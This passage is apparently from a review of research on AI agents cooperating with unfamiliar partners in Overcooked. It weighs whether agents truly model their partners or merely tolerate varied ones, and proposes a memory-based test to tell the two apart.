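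Agents may not need varied training partners to cooperate with unfamiliar ones. Jha, Carvalho and Liang (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, trained agents with a single partner across a huge range of automatically generated tasks, and report that the agents learned general cooperative skills that carried over to many new partners and tasks. Carroll and colleagues had suggested a similar experiment. An agent with one training partner gets little practice at telling partners apart, so flexible habits explain its success more easily than a learned ability to identify the partner.

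Another approach is to build agents that adjust to each partner as they play. *CooT* (2025) trains a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, to do this in Overcooked. In its human study, each participant played 21 scored games, one with each of seven agents in each of three kitchens. Unlike Carroll and colleagues' design, this lets researchers compare how the same person does with different agents. But people improve with practice, so such a study has to vary the order of the agents.

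### Knowing a partner or tolerating one

Most of the success with unfamiliar partners so far seems to come from tolerating more kinds of partner, not from modelling the particular partner in the game. The clearest case is the human-aware agent in the study by Carroll and colleagues. They describe it as adaptive because it sometimes led and sometimes followed, and chose its route around the counter to suit the person. But it had no memory, so it could respond only to the current state of the kitchen. In the terms used earlier for opponents, it reacted to its partner but did not adapt within the game. Training may have given it good expectations about people in general, but it could not learn how one person differed from another.

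Ruhdorfer concludes that his agents can correctly model the type of partner they are playing with. He recorded the agents' activity just after the LSTM while they played with different partners, reduced it to two dimensions, and tested whether a simple classifier could identify the partner or its type. This provides some evidence for his conclusion, but different partners also leave the kitchen in different states, with soups waiting or onions in unusual places. A classifier could use these differences even if the agent had no model of its partner. Ruhdorfer also did not test whether changing the activity would change how the agent treats its partner.

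One test he adapted from earlier work comes closer to separating the two. The agent's partner stands in the best place to collect a finished soup but does nothing. The agent should leave the soup to its partner at first, then infer after several steps that the partner is not going to move, and collect the soup itself. A single image of the kitchen looks the same whether the partner is about to act or will stay idle, so the agent needs memory to tell the difference. It could still pass by learning to step in whenever a soup has been waiting too long. Researchers could check this by giving it a second soup with the same partner. An agent that has learned about its partner should step in sooner the second time, while one with a fixed rule would wait as long as before.
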